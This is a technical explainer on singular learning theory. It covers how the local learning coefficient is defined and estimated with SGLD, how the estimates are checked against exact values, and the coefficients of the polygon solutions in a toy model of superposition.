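# Measured Learning Coefficients of Competing Solutions in Toy Models of Superposition and In-Context Regression

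## The learning coefficient and how it is estimated

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics about models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it from 2001 onward using algebraic geometry. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which measures the complexity of a fitted model. Since 2023, researchers have used λ to compare competing solutions within a single network. A solution here is a point, or a connected set of points, in the space of weights that does the task in one particular way. Most of this work studies two small systems. The first is an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) with more features to store than hidden dimensions, which can arrange the features in the plane as triangles, squares or pentagons. The second is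 a transformer, the architecture behind language models, trained on many regression problems, which can either learn regression in general or memorize the training problems. For both systems, researchers ask whether a tradeoff between loss and λ explains which solution prevails.

The common claim that training prefers simple solutions has no content without a measure of simplicity. The learning coefficient is one such measure, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that it keeps its value under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Parameter count can't separate two solutions of the same network, since both have the same count. The curvature of the loss around a solution can separate them, but it depends on how one writes the network down. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, shrinking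 the weights of one layer and enlarging those of the next by the same factor changes the curvature but leaves every output the same.

### Volume near a solution

Let L(w) be the population loss, the average loss of a network with weights w over the data distribution. For a solution w* at a local minimum of L, let V(ε) be the volume of the set of weights that lie in a ball around w* and have a loss within ε of L(w*). As ε goes to zero, V(ε) shrinks to zero at a rate set by an exponent λ, the learning coefficient.

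If a model has one weight w and its excess loss is w², the excess loss is below ε when |w| is below ε^(1/2). These weights fill an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The second interval is 10 times as long as the first at ε = 0.0001 (0.2 versus 0.02) and 100 times as long at ε = 0.00000001 (0.02 versus 0.0002). A solution with a lower λ is simpler in the sense that its weights can be less precise and still keep the excess loss below a small ε.

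In general, the volume near a solution follows

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is a positive rational number and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that usually matters much less. (Logarithms here are natural unless marked otherwise.) The excess loss w₁²w₂² on the square from −1 to 1 is a case where m isn't 1: the area within tolerance is 4ε^(1/2)(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. There is also a reading in terms of information. As Lau and colleagues put it, λ is the number of extra bits one needs to specify the weights when the tolerated error, already small, halves.

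A statistical model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and every small step in weight space changes the predictions to first order. Near the best weights of a regular model, the loss is quadratic in all d directions. Each direction contributes a factor of ε^(1/2) to the volume, so the volume scales as ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. The curvature of the loss affects only the constant c. Classical statistics could therefore measure a model's complexity by its number of parameters.

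Neural networks are usually not regular. If the outgoing weight of a hidden unit is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. Likewise, the outgoing weights of a ReLU unit that never activates can take any value. Directions like these add nothing to λ, and directions in which the loss rises like w⁴ add only 1/4. Deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row with no nonlinearity between them, are a simple example. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers doesn't change the product. When every layer has width d and the target map has full rank, a formula that Miki Aoyagi published in 2024 reduces to λ = d²/2 at any depth. A network with ten layers of width 100 therefore has λ = 5,000, while a regular model with the same 100,000 weights would have λ = 50,000.

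The gap can be far wider in practice. Lau and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,863,690 parameters on images of handwritten digits and estimated its learning coefficient at about 1,000.

All of these values belong to one neighborhood, so the coefficient is usually called the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The global coefficient in Watanabe's original theory is the smallest local coefficient among the best solutions. The local definition also applies to models other than neural networks. *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (2026) uses it for statistical models of test answers.

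λ is a measure of complexity for a particular model, though, and the task may look quite different. Lau and colleagues built an example to make the point. A single weight w between 0 and 1 blends two functions: the output is w⁸ times the identity function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. Anyone would call the identity simpler. But near w = 0, where the table rules, the squared error grows only like w¹⁶, so the table has λ = 1/16 while the identity has λ = 1/2. They grant the critic Joar Skalse that a bias toward low λ therefore can't explain on its own why networks learn functions that people find simple. It can still rank two solutions of one network, which is all that the studies of rival solutions need.

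### From volume to free energy

Bayesian learning starts from a prior, a probability distribution φ(w) over the weights before any data arrive. After n samples, it multiplies the prior by exp(−nL_n(w)), where L_n is the average loss on those samples, and normalizes the result to get the posterior. As n grows, probability shifts exponentially fast toward weights with lower loss.

The probability of a region of weight space is proportional to the integral of φ(w) · exp(−nL_n(w)) over that region. The region's free energy F is minus the logarithm of this integral, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. If the free energies of two regions differ by 3, the region with the lower free energy is e³, or about 20, times as probable as the other.

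In both one-weight models, λ is the coefficient of log n in the free energy. With a flat prior and excess loss w², the integral of exp(−nw²) is (π/n)^(1/2), so the free energy is ½ log n minus 0.57. With excess loss w⁴, it is ¼ log n minus 0.59. The same coefficient appears in general because most of the integral comes from weights whose excess loss is at most about 1/n. These weights have a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n.

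Watanabe proved the general statement. In the form that Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives it, the free energy is nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a random term that stays bounded as n grows. Lau and colleagues carried the result over to a ball around one solution. For comparing solutions one can shorten it to

F ≈ nL + λ log n + c.

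The first term penalizes a solution's loss and grows in proportion to n, while the second penalizes its complexity and grows only with log n. The remainder c contains the lower-order terms, including the effects of the multiplicity, the prior and random variation in the sample. For a regular model, λ = d/2, and the first two terms become the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard tool for choosing between statistical models.

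Watanabe (2022) points out in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* that approximations which stop at the log n term differ from the true free energy by a constant. The other two terms outgrow this constant, c, as n increases, but at moderate n it can determine which of two closely matched solutions has the lower free energy.

The expansion also requires the solution to be a local minimum of the population loss, with no equally good point nearby that has a lower λ. A further technical condition, relatively finite variance, limits how much the log-likelihood can fluctuate near the optimum. This condition holds automatically if some setting of the weights reproduces the data source exactly, as happens when researchers generate the labels with a network of the same kind. Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the condition is reasonable for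 real data.

### When the posterior switches

Suppose two solutions compete. Call one the earlier and the other the later, and let Δ always mean the later solution's value minus the earlier one's. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives

ΔF = nΔL + Δλ log n + Δc.

While ΔF is positive the earlier solution holds more of the posterior, and once it is negative the later one does. The switch comes at the critical sample size, where

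nΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0.

When the constants are equal, a switch requires ΔL and Δλ to have opposite signs. Typically, the later solution has lower loss and higher complexity. When n is small, the complexity term dominates and the posterior concentrates on the simpler, less accurate solution. As n grows, the loss term dominates instead.

As a hypothetical example, if the later solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a coefficient higher by 2, with equal constants, the condition becomes 0.01n = 2 log n, which gives n ≈ 1,457. (There is a second root just above n = 1, where the large-n approximation does not apply.) At n = 500 the free energy gap is −5 + 12.4 = 7.4, so the earlier solution is favored by about 1,700 to 1. At n = 3,000 the gap is −30 + 16 = −14, so the later solution is favored by more than a million to one. The switch is therefore fairly sharp, although the gap changes continuously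 with n.

In the same case, the neglected terms can move the switch from 1,457 to about 2,022 if Δc is 5, or to about 849 if Δc is −5. An error of up to half a unit in Δλ can put it anywhere between 1,042 and 1,885. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* that when the predicted switch falls at large n, small changes in the coefficients or constants rarely determine whether it exists, and the formula is more reliable there anyway. A prediction that a switch happens is therefore more reliable than a prediction of the n at which it happens.

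The units of L also matter, because L has to be a negative log-likelihood. For regression with Gaussian noise, L is the squared error divided by twice the noise variance, so halving the assumed variance doubles ΔL and makes the switch happen earlier.

If the two solutions have the same loss, the first term drops out and the gap is Δλ log n plus the constants. The simpler solution then has more posterior probability for all large n, by a factor that grows as a power of n. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use this case in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* to compare memorizing and generalizing solutions that both fit the training data almost perfectly.

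The expansion describes Bayesian learning with a large number of samples, n. It includes no learning rate, starting point or training steps, so it is not a theorem about gradient descent. Networks normally train on a fixed dataset or a stream of fresh examples with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes small steps computed on random batches, and their progress is measured by the number of steps. A change in which solution the posterior favors as n grows is called a Bayesian transition, while a move between solutions during training is called a dynamical transition. The two could coincide, and some resemblance is plausible because, under some conditions, the noise in SGD with a constant step size makes it behave roughly like a sampler from a posterior. Cullen and colleagues cite this argument but still treat the question of which solution the posterior favors separately from the question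 of when SGD moves. Lau and colleagues say only that they suspect λ plays a similar role for SGD. Testing this experimentally requires values of λ.

### The estimator

The exact value of λ comes from resolution of singularities, a procedure that changes coordinates until the excess loss looks like a product of powers of single variables. The exponents then give λ. Such a change always exists, but it is too laborious to find for a general network, so researchers estimate λ instead.

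The method goes back to Watanabe (2012), *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*. It reduces the influence of the data by a factor β, the inverse temperature, so that weights have probability proportional to exp(−nβ × excess loss). In the one-weight models, the average excess loss under this distribution is 1/(2nβ) when the excess loss is w², and 1/(4nβ) when it is w⁴. Multiplying either average by nβ gives λ. The same holds in general for large n, since the mass scales as (nβ)^(−λ) and the average excess loss is then λ/(nβ).

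Watanabe's version averages over the whole posterior, which for a large network would mean finding every good solution. Lau, Furman, George Wang, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei made it local. They first posted their estimator in 2023 and published the final version in 2025. It reads

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss over sampled weights − loss at the solution), with β = 1/log n.

The hat marks an estimate, which may differ from the true λ. To keep the samples near the solution w*, they add a penalty of (γ/2) times the squared distance from it. To draw the samples they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Each step is

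w ← w − (η/2) × [nβ × gradient of the batch loss + γ(w − w*)] + noise of variance η.

The gradient pulls the weights toward low loss, the γ term pulls them toward the solution w*, and the noise pushes them away from both. After enough steps, the weights fluctuate steadily around w*, and how far the loss rises as they do so determines λ̂. Each step takes about as much compute as a training step because it uses a small batch of the data.

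The user must choose β, η and γ, and a poor choice of any of them can spoil the estimate. The inverse temperature β sets how far above the minimum loss the chain typically samples. At β = 1/log n, the typical excess loss is λ log n / n, which is about 0.0014 for λ = 100 and a million samples. The estimate therefore describes the loss landscape at that height, whereas λ is defined in the limit as the excess loss goes to zero. In the expansion that Lau and colleagues give, the random error in λ̂ shrinks like 1/√(log n), so going from a thousand samples to a million divides it by only 1.4.

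In their experience, the step size η is the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain doesn't reach its steady state and λ̂ comes out too low. If it is too large, numerical errors build up and λ̂ comes out too high, or the computation diverges. They advise running the chain until the loss stops rising and discarding everything before that point. They warn that if the loss is still rising, even slowly, λ̂ may be much too low.

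*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) says that the localization strength γ should let the chain cover the volume of its own minimum without reaching neighboring ones. If γ is too large, its pull toward the solution outweighs the effect of the loss. For the w² model with nβ = 100, setting γ = 200 halves the estimate from 1/2 to 1/4, which is the correct coefficient for w⁴. Lau and colleagues conjecture that this soft pull gives the same coefficient as a hard boundary around the solution. They support the conjecture with experiments but leave the proof to later work.

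A chain can also escape to a region where the loss is lower than at w*. If the average loss along the chain falls below the loss at w*, λ̂ becomes negative. The factor nβ magnifies the effect. With a million samples, nβ is about 72,000, so an average loss just 0.001 below the starting point gives λ̂ ≈ −72. The true λ is never negative, so a negative estimate means that either the starting point wasn't a local minimum, as often happens with a snapshot from the middle of training, or the chain left its valley. Smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull reduce the problem, but make the chain explore too little. A partial escape is more troublesome because it lowers λ̂ without making it negative, so it is harder to detect.

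Local volume can also be estimated without SGLD. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes a related measure that needs only a few samples, whereas SGLD can take many passes through the data to converge. Even so, the studies of rival solutions have mostly used the SGLD estimator.

### Tests against known values

At first there was little reason to trust estimates of the learning coefficient for large networks. Furman and Lau (2024) acknowledged in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that the 2023 work had recovered true coefficients only for toy models with two parameters. Aoyagi's formula gives the true coefficient of deep linear networks of any size, so estimates for large networks of this kind could be checked against it.

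The main test used randomly built deep linear networks in six size classes, from about a thousand parameters to about 100 million, with 54 to 100 networks in each. Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler once per class, using steps 25 times smaller for the largest networks than for the smallest. The estimates tracked the theoretical values across the whole range, even when the team first had to find a solution by SGD instead of starting from the true weights. Some chains diverged and were excluded.

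A second test compared SGLD with a sampler that uses the full dataset at every step and corrects its own numerical errors. On a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two gave nearly the same estimates for datasets from 100 to 100,000 samples. SGLD was much faster. In a third test, rescaling the layers of a ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude left the estimate unchanged, provided the experimenters adjusted the sampler's step sizes to match.

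Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, identified a flaw in the linear-network test. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest λ among all the optimal solutions, but the earlier tests measured λ̂ at randomly drawn solutions, where the true value could be higher. The tests were therefore comparing λ̂ with a lower bound. Hitchcock and Hoogland fixed this by constructing solutions whose exact local coefficient they could compute. Some were "special", the most degenerate solutions a network has, and others were "generic", which are less degenerate on average.

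The experiments used five samplers on 100 problems per setting, with a million data points and 50,000 steps per chain, and discarded the first 90% of each chain. The networks used for special solutions had 100,000 to 100 million parameters, but the exact calculation for generic solutions becomes infeasible beyond about 10,000 parameters.

Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero. At those step sizes, however, a significant fraction of plain SGLD's chains tended to diverge. Two variants that adapt the step to each weight, RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less from run to run. They were also better at ranking pairs of solutions, which is often the purpose of a comparison. Their advantage was clear at 10 million parameters, narrower at 100 million and less clear at 100,000. In the small networks of the generic-solution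 test, two other samplers did best overall.

The estimation error depends on the kind of solution, which is the finding most relevant to comparing rival solutions. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic solutions but consistently underestimated the learning coefficient at the most degenerate ones. The two adaptive samplers overestimated it at generic solutions, which Hitchcock and Hoogland couldn't explain. If SGLD underestimates the coefficient of a simple early solution but is accurate for a complex later one, their order is still correct, but Δλ and the predicted critical sample size come out too large. Nobody has shown that the pattern carries over to nonlinear networks, but it is a reason to trust the sign of an estimated gap more than its size.

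Linear networks are also an easier test than general networks in one respect, because their λ always equals half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of optimal weights. This is the w² kind of degeneracy, in which each direction adds either 1/2 or nothing to λ. General networks can also have the w⁴ kind, in which a single direction adds only 1/4, but linear networks don't.

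No theorem guarantees that SGLD works in these settings. The standard guarantees require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland proved that the loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N, which violates this requirement when N exceeds 1. They call the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem. On a four-layer language model, whose true coefficients are unknown, they could compare only the stability of the estimates. They found that when the step size is too large, SGLD can return plausible but wrong values with no obvious sign of trouble, while RMSProp-SGLD fails visibly. The transformers that learn regression also have no known coefficients to calibrate against.

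### Values without sampling

In 2026 several groups extended the list of models whose coefficients can be worked out by hand or by algorithm. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give the first algorithm that returns the exact λ for any polynomial excess loss in two weights. The algorithm uses the Newton polygon. To draw it, one marks a point on a grid for each term of the polynomial, with the exponents as coordinates, then shades everything above and to the right of the marked points and fills in any dents. The diagonal of the grid enters the shaded region at (δ, δ), and after a suitable change of coordinates λ = 1/δ. For w₁² + w₂² the diagonal enters at (1, 1), so λ = 1, the value for a regular model with two parameters. For w₁²w₂⁴ it enters at (4, 4), so λ = 1/4. Finding the change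 of coordinates in a finite number of steps is the hard part, and earlier methods couldn't always do it. Sergeant-Perthuis et al. applied the algorithm to small networks that reuse the same two weights in every layer and found that λ can fall as layers are added.

Cullen and colleagues derived a formula that isn't limited to two weights, for shallow networks that square their hidden units. At a typical solution of a network that isn't too wide, each hidden unit with d inputs and p outputs contributes (d + p − 1)/2 to λ. This would be half the unit's number of weights, except that one is subtracted before halving because the input weights can be scaled up and the output weights down without changing the network's function. So λ at a typical solution of a nonlinear network can be almost as high as for a regular model of the same size, and it is much lower only at special solutions, such as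 those that leave some units unused. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound on λ at certain degenerate solutions of networks with one hidden layer and more general activation functions. The bound matches the known exact values when the network has a single input and can exceed them when there are more.

There is no such formula for a transformer. The autoencoder with polygon solutions is small enough that Chen and colleagues could compare estimated coefficients with theoretical ones for some of its solutions.

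## The polygon solutions and their coefficients

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built the autoencoder in *Toy Models of Superposition* to study why a single neuron in a large network often responds to several unrelated features of the input. They suspected that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features slightly overlapping directions, which they call superposition. The autoencoder must do this to store more features than it has hidden dimensions.

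The version in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* has six features and two hidden dimensions. Its output is

ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where x is a list of six feature values, W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, and b is a list of six biases. Each column of W is a vector in the plane that belongs to one feature. Multiplying by W adds up the vectors of the active features, and multiplying by Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns swapped) measures how far the sum points along each of the six vectors. The network has 18 adjustable numbers in all, 12 in W and 6 in b.

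In the original model, each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so several can be active at once. Chen and colleagues take the limit in which features are extremely rare. Each input then has exactly one active feature, which is equally likely to be any of the six, and its value μ is uniform between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error summed over the six outputs and averaged over inputs. It has a closed formula in this limit, which makes the model unusually easy to check.

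### Why the vectors form polygons

When feature i is active with size μ, the output for feature j is ReLU(μ Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ). The dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ is the product of the vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Ideally, the output is μ when j = i and zero for every other feature.

If two vectors are at least 90 degrees apart, their dot product is zero or negative, and the ReLU sets any interference to zero. Four vectors of length 1, spaced 90 degrees apart, with zero biases, therefore store four features perfectly. The plane cannot hold five vectors that are all at least 90 degrees apart. If five vectors are evenly spaced, neighboring vectors are 72 degrees apart, and each feature interferes with the outputs of its two neighbors.

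A negative bias reduces the leak because an output stays at zero until the signal exceeds a threshold. It also reduces the feature's own output, which longer vectors partly offset. The pentagon's vectors have a length of 1.17046, with a bias of −0.28230. The hexagon's neighboring vectors are only 60 degrees apart, so it requires a greater length, 1.32053, and a more negative bias, −0.61814.

The shapes are regular because the features are interchangeable and the best compromise spreads them evenly. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem of how repelling electric charges arrange themselves on a sphere. They too found a regular pentagon when they trained a network with five equally important, equally rare features and two hidden dimensions.

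### Eighteen critical points

The standard 4-gon leaves out two of the six features, and the standard 5-gon leaves out one. A left-out feature has a vector of length zero and a negative bias, so its output is always zero.

The network can slightly reduce its error on a left-out feature by always outputting the feature's average. If the output for that feature is a constant b, its error is b² on each of the five inputs where the feature is absent and 1/3 − b + b² on average where it is present. The total, 6b² − b + 1/3, is smallest at b = 1/12, which is the feature's mean value over all inputs. A superscript plus marks such a positive bias, so the 5⁺-gon is a pentagon whose sixth output is always 1/12. Each such bias lowers the loss by 1/144, or about 0.007.

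A superscript minus marks the opposite kind of change, in which a large negative bias switches off a vertex of the polygon. That vertex's output is zero for every input, so the 4⁻-gon represents three features and the 4⁻⁻-gon two. Chen and colleagues found minus variants only among the 4-gons. A 4-gon can have zero, one or two pluses and from zero to four minuses, which gives 15 combinations. With the 5-gon, the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon, the catalogue has 18 entries.

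Each entry is a connected family of critical points of the loss, which are points where the gradient is zero. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change any output, and the bias of a left-out feature can take any negative value. The left-out vector of a 5-gon can also be nonzero if it is short enough to stay below every threshold. Some members of a family therefore look irregular, although they compute the same function as the others. Chen and colleagues proved that all 18 families consist of critical points, but they do not claim to have found every critical point.

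The loss of each 4-gon is 1/18 times the number of features whose output is always zero. Such a feature adds 1/3 to the loss, the average of μ², whenever it is active, and it is active one time in six. The standard 4-gon leaves out two features, so its loss is 2/18, or 0.111. Each minus adds another 1/18, up to 1/3 for the 4⁻⁻⁻⁻-gon, which always outputs zero.

### Checking the hexagon's loss

For a polygon with negative biases, the closed formula gives each represented feature two kinds of error. Write s for the squared length of its vector and b for its bias. The error on the feature itself contributes

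(1 − s)² − 3(1 − s)b + 3b² + b³/s² + b³/s,

and each neighbor whose dot product p exceeds −b contributes (p + b)³/p. Adding these up over all six features and dividing by 18 gives the loss.

For the 6-gon, s is 1.32053², or 1.74380. The five terms of the first expression are 0.553238, −1.379317, 1.146291, −0.077673 and −0.135445, which sum to 0.107094. Neighbors are 60 degrees apart, so p is half of s, or 0.87190. Each neighbor contributes 0.25376³/0.87190 = 0.018741, so the two together contribute 0.037483. Vectors farther around the hexagon have negative dot products and contribute nothing. The total for one feature is 0.144577. Multiplying that by 6 and dividing by 18 gives 0.04819, the value Chen and colleagues report.

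About three quarters of the hexagon's loss is thus error on the active feature, and one quarter is leakage. The network outputs zero for an active feature smaller than about 0.35 and 1.13 for one of size 1. Leakage into a neighbor starts only when the active feature is larger than 0.71 and never exceeds 0.25.

The pentagon's five stored features contribute 0.01319 to its loss and the missing feature contributes 1/18, for a total of 0.06874. The plus in the 5⁺-gon lowers the loss by 1/144, to 0.06180.

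### A hexagon with no error on other data

A later post by Neubauer and Assis on the forum LessWrong seemed to contradict this ranking. They reported that the global minimum for six features and two hidden dimensions is a different hexagon, with vectors of length √2 and biases of −1. When they asked why the catalogue omits it, Zhongtian Chen replied that the loss isn't analytic there, because the point lies exactly on a boundary where an output switches on.

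In their experiments, however, an active feature always had the value 1. For such inputs, the √2 hexagon has exactly zero loss when only one feature is active. The active feature's output is 2 − 1 = 1. Its neighbors have a dot product of 1 with it, so their outputs are ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. The other features have negative dot products with it, so their outputs are also 0.

When sizes are uniform between 0 and 1, the same weights do much worse. The feature's own output is ReLU(2μ − 1), so the error is μ below μ = 1/2, where the output is zero, and 1 − μ above it. Each half contributes 1/24 to the mean squared error, and the neighbors' outputs stay at zero, so the loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. That is well above the catalogued 6-gon's 0.048, and above the loss of both pentagons. The weights aren't a critical point on these inputs either, since the formula shows that raising the biases slightly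 from −1 lowers the loss. The catalogue's ranking therefore still holds for uniform inputs. Even when active features always equal 1, the √2 hexagon is the best solution only if features are rarely active together. As Neubauer and Assis made their data denser, the solution with the lowest loss became first a pentagon and then various 4-gons.

### Exact coefficients by counting directions

Near the 5-gon, the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon, the loss is a sum of squares, so the learning coefficient is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises, as in a linear network.

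The only flat direction of the loss at the 6-gon is the rotation of all six vectors together. Chen and colleagues checked that the loss curves upward in the other 17 directions, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5.

The five stored features of the 5-gon have 15 weights and biases. Rotating the polygon doesn't change the loss, which leaves 14 directions in which the loss rises, so λ = 14/2 = 7. The sixth feature adds two weights and a bias. Small changes to these three parameters don't affect the loss, because the feature's output stays at zero and its vector is too short to activate any other output.

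Turning a 5-gon into a 6-gon fixes the length, direction and bias of the sixth vector. This adds three directions in which the loss rises, which increases λ by 3/2, from 7 to 8.5.

The 5⁺-gon also fixes three numbers, but for a different reason. Its sixth bias must be exactly 1/12, and both coordinates of its sixth vector must be zero. Because the bias is positive, the sixth output is always on, so any small movement of the vector away from zero changes that output and raises the loss. The coefficient is again 8.5. By this measure, outputting a feature's average takes as much precision as representing the feature, although the hexagon has a lower loss at the same complexity.

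By the same count, a regular polygon that stores k features has λ = (3k − 1)/2, which gives 10 for a heptagon and 11.5 for an octagon when the network has enough features to form them. Chen and colleagues searched for larger regular polygons that store every feature, and found none for any number of features from 9 to 203 that isn't a multiple of 4.

### Why the squares resist

The 4-gons look simpler but have no such clean count, because neighboring vectors of a square are at exactly 90 degrees and the biases are exactly zero, so the ReLU's input is zero, where its slope changes. If two neighbors lean toward each other by a small angle t, their dot product becomes about t, and each feature adds to the other's output, which increases the loss in proportion to t². If they lean apart by the same angle, the dot product is negative and the ReLU removes it, so the pair adds nothing to the loss.

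Along such an angle, the pair's contribution to the loss behaves like t² on one side of zero and is flat on the other. This function has a slope at zero but no single curvature. It isn't analytic, because no single power series describes it on both sides of zero. Watanabe's theory assumes an analytic loss, and the change of coordinates that yields λ depends on that assumption.

Chen and colleagues therefore treated each region around the square separately. With exactly four features, the network has 12 weights and biases, which leaves 11 directions besides the rotation. The coefficient is 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5, depending on the region from which one approaches the square. These values correspond to 8 to 11 directions in which the loss rises. The coefficient ranges from 3 to 4.5 with one vertex switched off, and from 1 to 2.5 with three off. If all four are off, the output is zero and stays zero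 after any small change to the weights, so the loss is flat and λ is exactly 0.

For six features the authors give no theoretical coefficient for the standard 4-gon or its variants. Those values have to come from sampling.

### Estimates against exact values

The toy model is a useful test of the SGLD estimator because exact coefficients are known for three of the solutions. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that without an exact value, it can be hard to tell whether a chain has converged, and that tuning the sampler can require a lot of resources. Chen and colleagues ran ten chains of 10,000 steps from each of the 18 critical points, with 5,000 data points and a weak pull toward the starting point (γ = 0.1). The spread in the table is the standard deviation across the chains they kept.

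| Solution | Loss | Exact λ | Estimated λ̂ | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 | 7.705 | 0.85 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 9.906 | 1.27 |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 9.027 | 0.59 |

All three estimates are too high, by 6 to 17 percent. Chance is probably not the whole explanation, because the errors all have the same sign. Each error is also about as large as the spread between single chains, and an average over most of ten chains should be closer to the truth than a single chain.

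One possible cause is the paper's rule of discarding any chain in which more than 5 percent of the samples had a lower loss than the critical point. The rule removes chains that have escaped to a better solution and would lower the estimate. It can also remove a chain that merely spent an unusual amount of time at low loss, which makes the average of the remaining chains too high.

The sampler's estimate for the 5⁺-gon is also 0.88 higher than its estimate for the 6-gon, although both have an exact coefficient of 8.5. The spreads are large enough that this gap is weak evidence of a difference. In a free energy comparison at n = 600, however, a gap of 0.88 in λ would add 5.6 units of free energy, enough to change the relative probability of the two solutions by a factor of about 280.

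The estimates correctly rank the 5-gon's coefficient below those of the 6-gon and the 5⁺-gon. The estimated differences are 1.32 for the 6-gon and 2.20 for the 5⁺-gon, while the exact difference is 1.5 in both cases.

For the 4-gons, the next table gives the loss followed by λ̂, with the sampler's step size in the last column.

| Vertices switched off | No plus | One plus | Two pluses | Step size |
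|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 / 5.30 | 0.104 / 5.76 | 0.097 / 6.20 | 0.00001 |
| 1 | 0.167 / 2.99 | 0.160 / 3.39 | 0.153 / 4.10 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.222 / 1.69 | 0.215 / 2.10 | 0.208 / 2.60 | 0.000001 |
| 3 | 0.278 / 1.02 | 0.271 / 1.62 | 0.264 / 1.90 | 0.000001 |
| 4 | 0.333 / 0.00 | 0.326 / 0.54 | 0.319 / 1.00 | 0.0000005 |

Solutions with lower loss have higher estimates along every row and up every column. Switching off a vertex frees its vector and bias, and if two neighboring vertices are off, the left-out vectors also have more room to move. Theory gives an exact value only for the completely silent network, 0, and the estimate there is 0.000 with no spread.

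Each plus raises the estimate by only about 1/2 here, compared with 3/2 for a pentagon. A plausible reason, for the standard 4-gon, is that its vertices have zero biases, so moving a left-out vector away from zero would interfere with at least one of their outputs. The vector is therefore already constrained without the plus, which adds a constraint only on the bias.

Many differences between neighboring entries are smaller than the spreads, so the broad ordering is more reliable than any single difference. The spreads reach 1.53 for the 4⁺-gon and lie between 0.74 and 1.00 for the solutions with two or three vertices off.

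### Step sizes tuned by hand

Chen and colleagues chose the step size by hand for each group of three solutions with similar loss, lowering it until most of the group's chains passed the 5 percent test. They could use steps of 0.00005 for the pentagons and the hexagon, a hundred times as large as those for the silent 4-gons. High-loss solutions need small steps because chains can easily move from them to lower-loss ones.

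This tuning may account for some of the fall in λ̂ down the table. Every chain had the same number of steps, so chains with smaller steps moved less far. Over 10,000 steps, the noise alone moves a free weight by about 0.7 at the largest step size but only about 0.07 at the smallest. A chain that hasn't had time to spread out gives too low an estimate, and the solutions with the smallest steps also have the lowest estimates. The tuning can't account for the whole fall, because the order also holds among solutions that shared a step size, including those with two and three vertices off.

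This kind of tuning requires knowing in advance where the solution is and what its loss should be. Following λ̂ during training therefore required one fixed setting for every snapshot, and the runs used a step size of 0.001, γ = 1 and 500 steps. That step size is 20 times the largest hand-tuned value and 2,000 times the smallest. It produced negative estimates at the most degenerate 4-gons because chains escaped to solutions with lower loss.

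A hypothetical escape shows how large the effect can be. The training runs used 1,000 data points, for which nβ is about 145. Suppose a chain starts at the 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻-gon, with a loss of 0.264, but soon falls to the 4⁺⁺⁻⁻-gon, with a loss of 0.208. Measured relative to the loss of the second polygon, the estimate would be about 2.6. But the estimator still subtracts the loss at the starting point, which lowers the estimate by 145 × 0.056, or about 8, to −5.4. Such an estimate depends as much on where the chain went as on where it began, though Chen and colleagues argue that the order of the estimates survives, with more degenerate solutions getting lower values.

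Other users of the estimator have had similar problems. Neubauer and Assis, who reproduced the original results before varying how often features are active, warn readers to ignore the absolute values of their estimates and to compare the estimates only within one data setting. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, also tuned the sampler by hand and found errors in the other direction. For linear networks that pass 100 inputs through a bottleneck of width r, the theoretical learning coefficient is 100r − r²/2. A curve fitted to the estimates had the right shape, but both of its leading coefficients were about 13 or 14 percent too small.

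Estimates for polynomial regression also fell below the theoretical values. A likely cause is that high powers of a number below 1 are nearly zero, so their coefficients have little effect on the sampler. The experiments also went up to degree 1,000 with only 500 data points, too few to determine every coefficient. Lakkapragada instead suggests that limiting the inputs to a short interval makes different polynomials equivalent, but that can't be right, because two polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere.

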